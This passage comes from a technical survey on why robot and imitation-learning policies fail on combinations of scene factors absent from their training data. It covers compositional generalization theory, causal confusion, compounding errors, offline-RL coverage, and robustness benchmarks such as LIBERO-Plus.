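Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. A network received five numbers for each of two sprites (two coordinates, shape, size and colour) and had to draw the scene. In the main training set of 100,000 pictures, each sprite varied freely while the other stayed fixed. This is the same L-shaped pattern as the seen cells of the kitchen grid. The front sprite had two fixed settings instead of one, so that no part of the back sprite stayed hidden throughout.

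They compared two networks of similar size. The *monolithic* one computed the picture from all ten numbers together. The *compositional* one drew each sprite separately and then combined the drawings with a fixed overlay rule. They scored the networks by R², which is 1 for perfect pictures, 0 for a network that always produces the average picture, and negative for a network that does worse than that.

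| Training pictures | Network | R² on seen combinations | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | monolithic | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random combinations | compositional | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One sprite fixed, the other varied | monolithic | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite fixed, the other varied | compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Diagonal band | compositional | 0.954 | 0.945 |
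| One sprite fixed, some positions missing | compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The monolithic network did well after training on random combinations, so it had the capacity for the task. After training on the L-shaped data, it fitted the combinations it had seen, but did worse on the whole range than a network that ignores its input. The compositional network's performance barely dropped. When the researchers narrowed the diagonal until parts of the back sprite were always hidden, its R² on all combinations dropped to 0.589, with large differences between runs. When they removed some positions from training, the errors appeared exactly at those positions.

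This supports the theorem, but the compositional network received the correct division of the ten numbers into two sprites and an overlay rule close to the one that produced the pictures. The theorem's premises are also stricter than necessary. A version of the network that represented transparency explicitly still reached 0.979 on all combinations, even though it violated sufficient support because the colour of a transparent pixel has no effect on the picture.

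### How many combinations ordinary networks need

Without a built-in rule, several functions may fit the training data equally well but give different outputs for the empty cells. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the training loss does not distinguish between these functions, so something else must favour the right one. Gaudi and colleagues tested an image generator without such a preference, training it on celebrity photographs of blond men, non-blond men and non-blond women, but no blond women. Under the additive rule of Mahajan and colleagues, these three groups would determine the fourth. But when the researchers requested blond women, the generator gave some of them beards. Its score for matching the requested attributes was 41, compared with 97 for a generator trained on all four groups. Adding a training term that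 pushed the generator to treat hair colour and gender as independent raised the score to 85 with the same three groups of photographs.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, measured how many combinations standard image classifiers need. Each test involved two attributes, such as colour and shape, with n values each, and the training set paired every value with k values of the other attribute. For networks trained from scratch, the results fell into three ranges:

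- With up to about 10% of the combinations, accuracy on the unseen ones was at chance level.
- With 25% to 75%, it reached 60% to 80%.
- Only with more than 75% did it exceed 90% on most datasets.

Training on up to four times as many images of the same few combinations made little difference, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 percentage points lower than on seen ones. If anything, these figures make the networks look better than they are, because the researchers chose the version of each network that scored highest on the test combinations.

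The same work proves that k = 2 can be enough. If a network represents an image as the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape, and these vectors are as independent as possible, two partners per value are enough for a perfect classifier. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations instead of more than 75. In the experiments, this additive structure became strong only at high coverage, when there was little left to gain from it. Image models with large-scale pretraining, such as CLIP and DINOv2, already had some of this structure and did better than the networks trained from scratch, though they too kept improving with more combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that such a structure, with different attributes along perpendicular directions, is necessary as well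 as helpful.

The choice of partners matters too. Suppose the first two of four colours occur only with the first two of four shapes, and the last two colours only with the last two shapes. Each colour and each shape has two partners, but no combination links the two blocks. Fitting a sum of a colour term and a shape term to these data therefore does not determine its values for combinations across the blocks. Adding one combination of a colour from one block and a shape from the other would determine them all.

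Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, observed this effect in small linear networks that learn facts about relations between entities. The networks represented each relation as a step in space, and one relation was equivalent to two others in succession. At first, the facts about this relation involved different entities from the facts about the two-step paths, so the data did not link the single step to the sum of the two. Networks with two or three layers got about 3% of the withheld combinations right, and more training on the same facts changed this by less than a percentage point. With one added fact that joined the ends of a known path, the networks got all of the withheld combinations right.

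Wang and colleagues trained their robot on a set that linked every pair of choices. The robot needed only 25% of its task combinations, a far smaller share than the image classifiers trained from scratch needed.

### From pictures to actions

A picture of two sprites contains both of them, but an arm command is a single movement that usually depends on one object, which the goal determines. Adding the movement for grasping a kettle to the movement for opening a microwave gives a movement that does neither. A more suitable composition function for a policy would select the object named in the goal, ignore the rest, and act on that object. If the kitchen robot had this rule built in, its recordings of a closed microwave would be enough, whatever state the cabinet was in.

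The rule is not always right. If an open cabinet door blocked the way to a closed microwave, the arm would have to go around the door, and none of the five seen cells contains that detour. The researchers could write down C in advance for drawing sprites, but a policy has to learn much of it.

The theorem applies better to predicting the next state than to choosing an action. Like a picture, a next state includes every entity, and two entities that are not touching do not affect each other's next state. In that case, C just places the separate predictions side by side.

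Duan and colleagues also point out that generating an image takes one step and involves no environment that responds, whereas a policy's early errors change the states it meets later. A kitchen robot that was free to practise could open the cabinet itself, but exploration does not always help. In Duan and colleagues' driving tests, the training environment produces only cars or only bicycles, so the learner cannot create mixed traffic.

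### Mechanisms with few inputs

*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a known composition function. It describes a scene as the result of many small mechanisms, each of which takes a few inputs. Someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can imagine it from a chicken eating rice, because the interaction between beak and rice is the same. The paper proves that generalizing to a new combination is possible if, for every mechanism, some training combination covered all the inputs that the mechanism will receive. This training combination can be different for each mechanism.

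For the aligned cubes, this gives a more precise picture than the figure of 0.8%. The demonstrations cover every input of a mechanism that reads the position of one cube, but only 5 of the 25 inputs of a mechanism that reads two, for example to avoid a collision. The relevant measure is again t-way coverage, where t is now the number of objects that a mechanism reads. The fewer objects each mechanism reads, the more new combinations the policy could handle.

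A learner still has to discover the mechanisms. Kong and colleagues prove that it can do so from data under certain conditions, including that variables at the same level of description do not directly influence one another. They suggest adding levels where this condition fails, as it would for two cubes that push against each other. Their experiments test image generation from complicated descriptions. The higher scores are encouraging but do not show that the model found the right mechanisms, or that a robot policy would.

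### Changing numbers of objects

All the definitions so far assume a fixed number of parts, but a street may have two pedestrians one day and five the next. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) extends causal models to such scenes by using one mechanism for each type of object. For example, the mechanism for a car's braking takes as input all the signals that control the car and all the pedestrians in its path, however many there are.

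An impossibility result shows that for any set of observed scene types and any new one, there are two models that agree on everything observed but disagree about the new scene. In one example, the first model has a car brake if any of its signals tells pedestrians to walk, and the second has it brake if an odd number of its signals do. Both allow for some random error. With one signal, the two rules are identical. With two signals that both show "walk" and nobody crossing, the probability of braking is 80% under the first rule and 20% under the second. No amount of data from roads with one signal per car can distinguish between the two rules.

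Knowing which objects influence which makes inference possible again, under a condition similar to that of Kong and colleagues. If there are no hidden common causes, one can predict how a car in a new scene responds as long as some car in the training scenes had a matching set of influences whose values covered at least the same range. Knowing how the influences combine relaxes this condition further. For example, if braking depends only on whether any signal shows "walk", data from cars with one signal also cover cars with two.

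In simulated traffic, Ejaz and Bareinboim trained neural versions of these models on 10,000 samples per scene without supplying the combination rule. The models transferred well to cars with no more influences than the cars in training, often with about a hundredth of the error of simpler methods. They failed on a car with two signals after training on a scene where no car had more than one, but adding data from another scene restored their accuracy. Similarly, if a robot's training data never includes more than one obstacle at a time, it is uncertain how the robot will act when there are two.

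## Why a policy fails on combinations it was not shown

Recordings cannot guarantee that a policy will act correctly in a combination they do not contain. The argument has four steps:

1. The training loss depends only on the policy's actions in recorded states.
2. Many functions fit those states equally well and differ elsewhere.
3. Which of these functions training produces depends on the network and the optimiser.
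4. Nothing in the data therefore guarantees the right action in other states.

### What the recordings leave open

Behaviour cloning maximises an average over the recorded states only. If the policy is smooth, the recordings also constrain its actions in nearby states. Suppose that moving a distance d in state space can change the action by at most L · d. Opening the kitchen cabinet fully moves it 37 times the most that noise ever shifts its starting position, so the bound on the change in action is 37 times as large.

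Other functions fit the training data equally well. Let m measure how far the microwave is closed, from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), and let c measure how far the cabinet is open, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). In the earlier grid of nine configurations, the product m · c is zero in all five seen cells, because in each of them either the microwave is open or the cabinet is closed. In the four unseen cells it is above zero. Adding any multiple of m · c to the joint velocities therefore does not change the training loss. When the cabinet is open, one of the resulting policies opens the microwave as usual, and another swings the arm into the cabinet door.

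Which function training finds can depend on details that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a robot has two jobs, and people always open the microwave with the cabinet open and always move the kettle with the cabinet closed:

| | Cabinet open | Cabinet closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal: microwave** | recorded | never recorded |
| **Goal: kettle** | never recorded | recorded |

The goal g is 1 for the microwave and −1 for the kettle. The cabinet's state c is k when open and −k when closed, where k depends on the unit of measurement. A very simple policy computes w₁g + w₂c and is trained to output 1 for the microwave and −1 for the kettle. In the data, c is always k times g, so gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, changes w₂ by k times as much as w₁. If both weights start at zero, training ends at w₁ = 1/(1 + k²) and w₂ = k/(1 + k²), and these weights fit every recording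 exactly.

If the goal is the microwave but the cabinet is closed, the output is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²). With k = 1/3 this is 0.8, and the robot correctly goes to the microwave. With k = 3 it is −0.8, and the robot goes to the kettle. The two cases have the same recordings and the same final loss of zero, and differ only in the unit of the cabinet position.

Large networks have biases of this kind too, though these are harder to calculate. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a policy learns to rely on an irrelevant feature when that feature is easier to learn than the relevant one, even if the relevant one predicts the action better. The type of model also matters. Duan and colleagues found in maze, driving and multi-agent tests that behaviour cloning with a diffusion model, which generates its output by gradually removing noise, handled unseen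 combinations better than ordinary behaviour cloning. The diffusion model also received information about the test scene as an extra input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

Networks often extrapolate well, so a policy should not be expected to fail every time. Wang and colleagues' robot extrapolated well, and so, to a lesser extent, did the pretrained image models that Uselis and colleagues tested. These successes do not refute the fourth step of the argument, because they depend on whether the way the network extrapolates suits the task, and we cannot use the recordings to check this for configurations they do not contain. The simple policy above, for example, extrapolated correctly with one unit of measurement and incorrectly with another.

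### Causal confusion

A robot that goes to the kettle because the cabinet is closed shows *causal confusion*. Its policy relies on a feature that occurs alongside the right action in the data but isn't a reason to take it. Armengol Urpí and colleagues check for this in a controlled test of their own method in the kitchen.

The term "causal confusion" comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper describes a driving policy that receives images of the road and of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can learn to brake when the light is on. Suppose a recorded drive has 500 steps and the driver brakes once, for 50 steps. If the light lags the brake by one step, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of braking and the first step after it, so it is right 99.6% of the time. But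 a car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simple control tasks: a car that must rock its way out of a valley (MountainCar), a one-legged hopping robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two policies with identical networks and the same demonstrations from programs trained by reinforcement learning. The "confounded" policy also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The "original" policy received random noise in place of that number, or a screen without the symbol.

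Both policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the original policy approached the demonstrator's performance, while the confounded one needed many more to catch up or failed altogether. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower prediction error than the original but earned less reward. Testing on held-out demonstrations therefore cannot reveal the problem, because the misleading feature is as helpful there as in training.

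They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by another group, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two policies had identical architectures, but only one of them could see where the car had been:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
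| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common special case of this, the *copycat problem*, in which a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

These results are from small networks, but much larger ones have failed in the same way. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told three such policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, which is a task from a different part of the collection.

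They then reproduced the failure on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, on two sets of recordings. One set paired the first camera viewpoint with one object and its instruction, and the other paired the second viewpoint with a different object and instruction. This is the two-by-two table above, with the viewpoint in place of the cabinet. On the swapped pairings, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials and often did the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction. Its pretraining had not made it rely on the instruction strongly enough to override the viewpoint.

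Some researchers dispute the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites work that blames such failures on the policy's own actions, which gradually carry it into states unlike the training data. The paper calls the whole class of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning". The two explanations are hard to separate in driving, where the previous action is both the misleading feature and a cause of the next state. They are easier to separate in the viewpoint experiment, because the arm's actions cannot move the camera.

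### Why more recordings from the same source do not help

A thousand further recordings of the two jobs would fill the same two cells of the table and leave the other two empty. Following the goal and following the cabinet would still fit equally well. Xing and colleagues express this with *mutual information*, I(u, v), which measures how much a relevant factor u, such as the instruction, reveals about an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint. They scale it by the *entropies* H(u) and H(v), which measure how varied each factor is. For two equally large sets of recordings that share no values of either factor, they obtain

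2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sets. If each set has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, the highest possible value. With five equally likely instructions and five equally likely viewpoints in each set, C is about 9.3 bits and the result falls to 0.30. The number of recordings does not appear in the formula.

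Variety within the two sets is also only a partial solution. Even at 0.30, the viewpoint still shows which set a recording came from, and every pairing across the sets is still missing. In simulation, more variety generally made policies less dependent on the viewpoint, perhaps because following the instruction becomes easier to learn than memorising many viewpoints. But the kind of variety mattered. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own, one policy's success on new pairings fell to zero.

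A few demonstrations of a new kind can help more than many of the same kind. In the experiment with the real arm, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success on the swapped pairings rose from 20% to 75%, though the data still didn't include those pairings. The added demonstrations showed that the viewpoint could change without changing the right action, much as one added fact joined two separate blocks of data in Rydel's networks.

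If every pairing is present but some are rare, the existing data may be enough, because selecting among the demonstrations can change how often each pairing appears. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. Each movement occurred mostly, but not exclusively, with one background colour. The researchers selected demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's performance, and so removed many that combined horizontal pulling with a white background. The policy then succeeded in 84% of trials.

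Statistics on the recordings usually cannot identify the true causes. A standard test asks whether an input still says something about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues applied it to MountainCar with the previous action as an added input:

| Input | Information about the action | Information once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
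| Second true cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Misleading input | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

None of the three inputs is a cause by this test, because the car's present state follows exactly from its previous state and action, and so adds no information once those are known. A fixed goal also fails the test. In the kitchen, the goal stays the same throughout a task, so the test would wrongly indicate that it has no influence on the action.

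De Haan and colleagues' solution was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by trying policies in the environment or asking the demonstrator about selected states. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. A learner with a fixed dataset can't try policies or question the demonstrator. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) only requires somebody to vary the starting state, but nobody did this for the kitchen recordings.

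Guo and colleagues wanted to train a small network to correct the actions of a large, unchanged policy, using a human operator's corrections. The training label is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and learn to imitate the operator from scratch. They prove that learning the correction with this input has the same solutions as imitating the operator from scratch for any training set, so no dataset can fix the problem. They fix it by leaving the large policy's action out of the small network's input.

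### How small errors compound

A policy can also fail without any misleading feature, because one mistake leads to a state where the next mistake is more likely. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the probability that the policy chooses a wrong action in a state from the demonstrator's distribution. The loss at each step is at most 1. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake and incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step.

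The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is at most ε, and it costs T − t + 1. The expected cost is therefore at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this argument informally. The rigorous bound of εT² comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*.

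For a task of 280 steps, slightly longer than the average kitchen recording, with a 0.001 probability of error at each step, the bound is 280² × 0.001, or about 78 steps lost. If we assume the worst case, in which the robot never recovers from a mistake, the exact expected loss is about 36 steps. About 76% of runs contain no mistake, and the others lose about 147 steps on average. Doubling the length of the task would quadruple the bound.

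Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It trains a policy on the demonstrations, runs it, and asks the demonstrator for the right action in each state the policy visited. It adds these answers to the dataset, trains again on everything, and repeats the cycle. The policy thus learns how to act after its own mistakes. With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most

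uTε + a constant,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

If u is 1, the first term is 280 × 0.001 = 0.28, compared with 78 for behaviour cloning. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because it leaves out the constant and because ε now refers to states that the learned policies visit, where the right action may be harder to learn. The value of u also depends on the task. It is small if the arm drifts only a little and the demonstrator can bring it back. If the arm knocks the kettle to the floor and nobody can recover it, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again about 78.

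DAgger remains a standard method. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant to test whether compounding errors explain why robots do better when they carry out several actions between observations. But DAgger needs a demonstrator and a robot that can practise, and a fixed dataset provides neither. DAgger also adds only states that the policy reaches. If every practice run starts with the cabinet closed, the new data will contain few or no scenes with the cabinet open and everything else untouched.

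Both bounds assume that the test starts in the same kinds of scene as the training, because ε comes from those scenes. Neither bound therefore applies to a test that starts in an unseen combination. Compounding errors can also create unseen combinations. For instance, the arm may brush the kettle on its way to the microwave and continue in a scene that nobody recorded.

### Newer theory on compounding errors

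*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows how the quadratic bound depends on the amount of data. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, behaviour cloning with N recordings has an expected extra cost of at most about |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of states. For the 1,024 configurations of ten on/off kitchen items, reducing this bound to a single step would take about 80 million recordings. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes no generalisation from one state to another. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, even methods that can query the demonstrator, such as DAgger, do no better than behaviour cloning.

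More recent results are more favourable to behaviour cloning when actions are discrete and less favourable when they are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain that when actions are discrete, as in choosing the next word of a text, training with the log loss can remove the harmful effect of a long task. The policy then has a realistic chance of choosing exactly the demonstrator's action at every step. This guarantee does not carry over to continuous actions, because a learned joint velocity, for example, almost never exactly equals the demonstrated one.

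For continuous actions, the error can provably grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the physical system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small push die away on their own. The proof is a precise version of the underdetermination argument. It constructs two systems, each with its own demonstrator, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either demonstrator poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well makes at least one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially.

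The result covers any method that learns from the recordings alone, including offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learned policy is smooth and any randomness in it does not depend on the state. One way around the result is to use a more complex policy that the proof does not cover, such as one that commits to several actions at a time. In a simulation of a difficult system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and diffusion policies that executed four or eight actions at a time did better still. All of these policies initially did better than sending no command, but eventually did worse.

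The other way to avoid this result is to collect better data. Plain behaviour cloning has limited compounding error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the states around the demonstrator's path and the demonstrator corrects deviations. Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem on unseen combinations also required small independent variations of every part. The kitchen recordings contain little variation of this kind.

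Executing several actions at a time, known as *action chunking*, is now almost universal in robot learning, but it works only partly because it reduces compounding errors. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose one action at a time, but from an observation several steps old, did as well as action chunking or better. Chunking did reduce compounding errors, but its benefit did not come from making fewer decisions per task. In other tests, part of the benefit came from an effect like averaging over several different policies.

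### Errors in estimated value

Offline reinforcement learning adds a source of error of its own. The estimated value of an action is usually trained towards

r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ that the robot could take next. Suppose ten actions are available, each worth 5, and the network estimates nine of them correctly and the tenth at 8. The maximum picks out the 8, and the error then spreads to the values of earlier states. A learner that could practise would try the tenth action and find out that it is worth only 5. With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the estimate.

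The *coverage coefficient* measures how far a policy strays from the data. Let d(s, a) be the share of the policy's time spent in state s taking action a, and let μ(s, a) be the corresponding share in the data. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Since d is never more than C times μ, the policy's average error is at most C times the average error on the data. A policy that behaves exactly like the demonstrator in the same scenes has C = 1.

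If the entities vary independently, both in the data and under the policy, the coefficient for their configurations is the product of the coefficients for the individual entities. For example, if each of ten entities is in some state twice as often under the policy as in the data, the configuration combining those ten states is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common under the policy. An average error of 0.001 on the data could then become about 1 under the policy, which may be as large as the rewards.

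A missing combination makes the coefficient infinite, however well the data cover each entity. In the grid for the microwave and the cabinet, the microwave is closed in 30% of the recorded moments and the cabinet is open in 20%. If a test always starts with the microwave closed and the cabinet open, the ratios for the two doors are 1/0.3 and 1/0.2, or about 3.3 and 5. If the doors were independent, the combined ratio would be the product of these, about 17. But the recordings never show a closed microwave with an open cabinet, so the actual ratio is 1/0, which is infinite.

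The coefficient is a worst case and can be too pessimistic. If the error in the estimated value depended on the state of only one entity, the relevant ratio in the ten-entity example would be 2 instead of 1,024. This smaller ratio is of limited use, however, because the long-run value of a state often depends on several objects jointly, even when they are not currently interacting.

### Why staying close to the data is safe but limited

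Conservative offline methods try to keep the coefficient small. Some penalise the policy for choosing actions that differ from the recorded ones. Conservative Q-learning instead adds a penalty to the training of the value estimates, averaged over the recorded pairs (s, a):

log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the sum is over all possible actions a′. The first term is close to the highest estimated value of any action in that state. The penalty is therefore small only if the recorded action has a higher estimate than the alternatives, and an action that nobody recorded can no longer win through a lucky overestimate.

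However, the penalty uses only states from the dataset, so it does not directly affect the values in an unfamiliar configuration. Duan and colleagues tested a policy trained with conservative Q-learning on unseen combinations of vehicles in a simulated roundabout. The estimated values were similar to those for familiar traffic, which they interpret as a sign of memorisation.

Penalties on unfamiliar states can teach a policy to stay within the recorded configurations, which is useful when the robot itself might knock something over, but they cannot help once a person has left the cabinet open. From that starting scene, every policy, including the demonstrator's own, has an infinite coverage coefficient because the starting state is missing from the data. Closing the cabinet first would return the scene to a configuration in the data, but the kitchen recordings do not show anybody closing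 it.

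## What tests of robot policies show

Researchers have to test whether a policy handles an unseen combination, because that depends on how its network extrapolates. Most tests vary a few *factors*, which are properties of the scene such as an object's position, the table's height or the camera's angle. Researchers record demonstrations of the task in some combinations of factor values, train a policy on them, and run it in other combinations.

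### Choosing which combinations to record

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, studied whether a policy could handle the whole grid if people recorded only a small part of it. For N factors of k values each, showing each value once takes only about kN changes to the scene. They compared several plans for choosing which combinations to record. The table shows these plans for four objects and four table heights, where (2, 1) means the second object at the first height.

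| Plan | Combinations recorded |
|---|---|
| No variation | (1, 1) |
| Single factor | (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) |
| Diagonal | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) |
| L | (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, 4) |
| Stair | (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3), (4, 3), (4, 4) |
| Random | cells drawn at random |
| Complete | all 16 |

The L plan is the same as base-choice testing. Like L, Stair changes one factor at a time, but it never returns to the starting arrangement, so its combinations are more varied.

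They first tested the plans in simulation, with ten values for each of five factors: object position, object texture, table texture, camera position and distracting objects. When only two factors varied in a pick-and-place task, Diagonal, L and Stair needed 20 changes to nearly match the result of recording all 100 combinations. Diagonal's success is surprising because its recordings, like those of the four aligned cubes, never isolate the effect of one factor. It probably succeeded because four of the five factors change the camera image but not the movement, so the policy mostly had to learn to ignore them. When all five factors varied, only Stair clearly beat Random.

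The real robot had a harder test, which was to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. Five factors varied, with four values each. Fork type, fork position, container type and table height affected the movement, and the fifth factor was table texture. The L plan covered 16 of the 1,024 possible combinations, with ten demonstrations of each. For every pair of factors, the researchers then tested the nine unseen combinations of new values, for a total of 90 settings.

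| Training data | Settings solved |
|---|---|
| 160 varied demonstrations (L) and BridgeData V2 | 59 of 90 |
| 160 varied demonstrations (L) only | 28 of 90 |
| 160 demonstrations without variation and BridgeData V2 | 22 of 90 |

BridgeData V2 is a public collection of robot recordings from other places and tasks. The policies that solved 59 and 22 settings both trained on it, so the difference between them comes from the variation in the new demonstrations. The policy that solved 28 trained on varied new demonstrations but not on BridgeData V2. Image encoders pretrained by other groups were no substitute for robot data. Gao and colleagues tried two with their weights frozen, and the resulting policies solved two and none of 27 settings, compared with 15 with BridgeData V2.

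The best policy's 59 successes were spread unevenly over the pairs (each out of nine):

| | Fork type | Container type | Table height | Table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fork position** | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **Fork type** | | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Container type** | | | 5 | 6 |
| **Table height** | | | | 4 |

Fork position and table height were the worst pair, probably because a new position at a new height requires a grasp that no demonstration contains. Gao and colleagues conclude that combining works best when at least one factor is purely visual, but their figures support this only weakly. The policy solved 23 of the 36 settings that involved table texture (64%) and 36 of the 54 that did not (67%). Fork type raises the second figure, because the forks were similar enough to need much the same grasp. When settings that involved fork type are excluded, the policy solved 15 of 27 with table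 texture and 12 of 27 without it, a small difference in the expected direction.

The researchers also tested the robot in two other kitchens. A policy trained on Stair data and BridgeData V2 succeeded in 31 of 40 trials there (77.5%), while the L version succeeded in 24 and the version without variation in one. The kitchens had new countertops, lighting and clutter, so the trials mixed unseen parts with unseen combinations.

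### Changes of appearance and changes of arrangement

Since then, much of the testing has moved to *vision-language-action models*, large policies such as π0 that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Their most common test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many of them succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in object position, so a policy can score well by repeating memorised movements.

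When the researchers moved the objects further, the success rates of π0 and another model, OpenVLA, fell to zero at displacements above 0.2 simulator units. The newer π0.5 still succeeded at displacements up to about 0.4. The arm often reached for the object's original position, even after the researchers had removed the object. One of their tests comes close to an unseen combination, in this case of tasks done in sequence. A model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

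*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark of 10,030 altered LIBERO tasks. The alterations fall into seven types: background, lighting, image noise, wording of the instruction, camera, starting pose of the arm, and object layout. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official protocol, in which a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations and attempts each altered task once. The table gives success rates in per cent for two models that Fei and colleagues tested and two later models: MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026).

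| Model | Background | Lighting | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3 | 88.7 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 |
| MCF-Proto | 93.3 | 98.3 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 82.1 |
| ΔWAM | 94.1 | 86.8 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 |

The first two columns show changes in appearance, which all four models handle well. The last two show changes in arrangement, where results vary far more. ΔWAM scores almost perfectly when the arm's starting pose changes but is the weakest of the four on object layout, so progress on one kind of rearrangement may not carry over to another. A new camera angle falls between appearance and arrangement, because it moves everything in the image but nothing in the scene. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another model and found the same pattern, with scores of 94% to 95% for background and lighting and 61% to 66% for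 starting pose and camera.

Overall scores have risen quickly. Fei and colleagues measured 53.6% for π0, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5 at 84.6%. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8%, but this is hard to reconcile with its own scores by type, which would average at most 83.4% on the benchmark's usual mix of tasks, even if the model never failed under image noise.

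"Object layout" covers two changes, extra objects on the table and a new position for the target. When Fei and colleagues tested them separately, extra objects barely affected five of the ten models, whereas moving the target caused a large drop in performance. For the kitchen with the open cabinet, this suggests that a cabinet off to one side may well have little effect on a policy, but it is weak evidence about a cabinet door in the arm's way.

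Many of these tests use unseen parts, since the standard recordings contain no shifted cameras or altered starting poses at all. The same benchmark paper also reports what happens when two changes occur together. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one of them, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change removed a fixed share of the successes regardless of the other, then

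s₁₁ / s₀₀ = (s₁₀ / s₀₀) · (s₀₁ / s₀₀).

If two changes affected a policy independently, a policy that kept 80% of its successes under one change and 70% under the other would keep 56% under both (0.8 × 0.7). In 2,000 trials per condition, OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. Testing one change at a time therefore makes such a policy look more robust than it is.

### Which parts of an instruction policies follow

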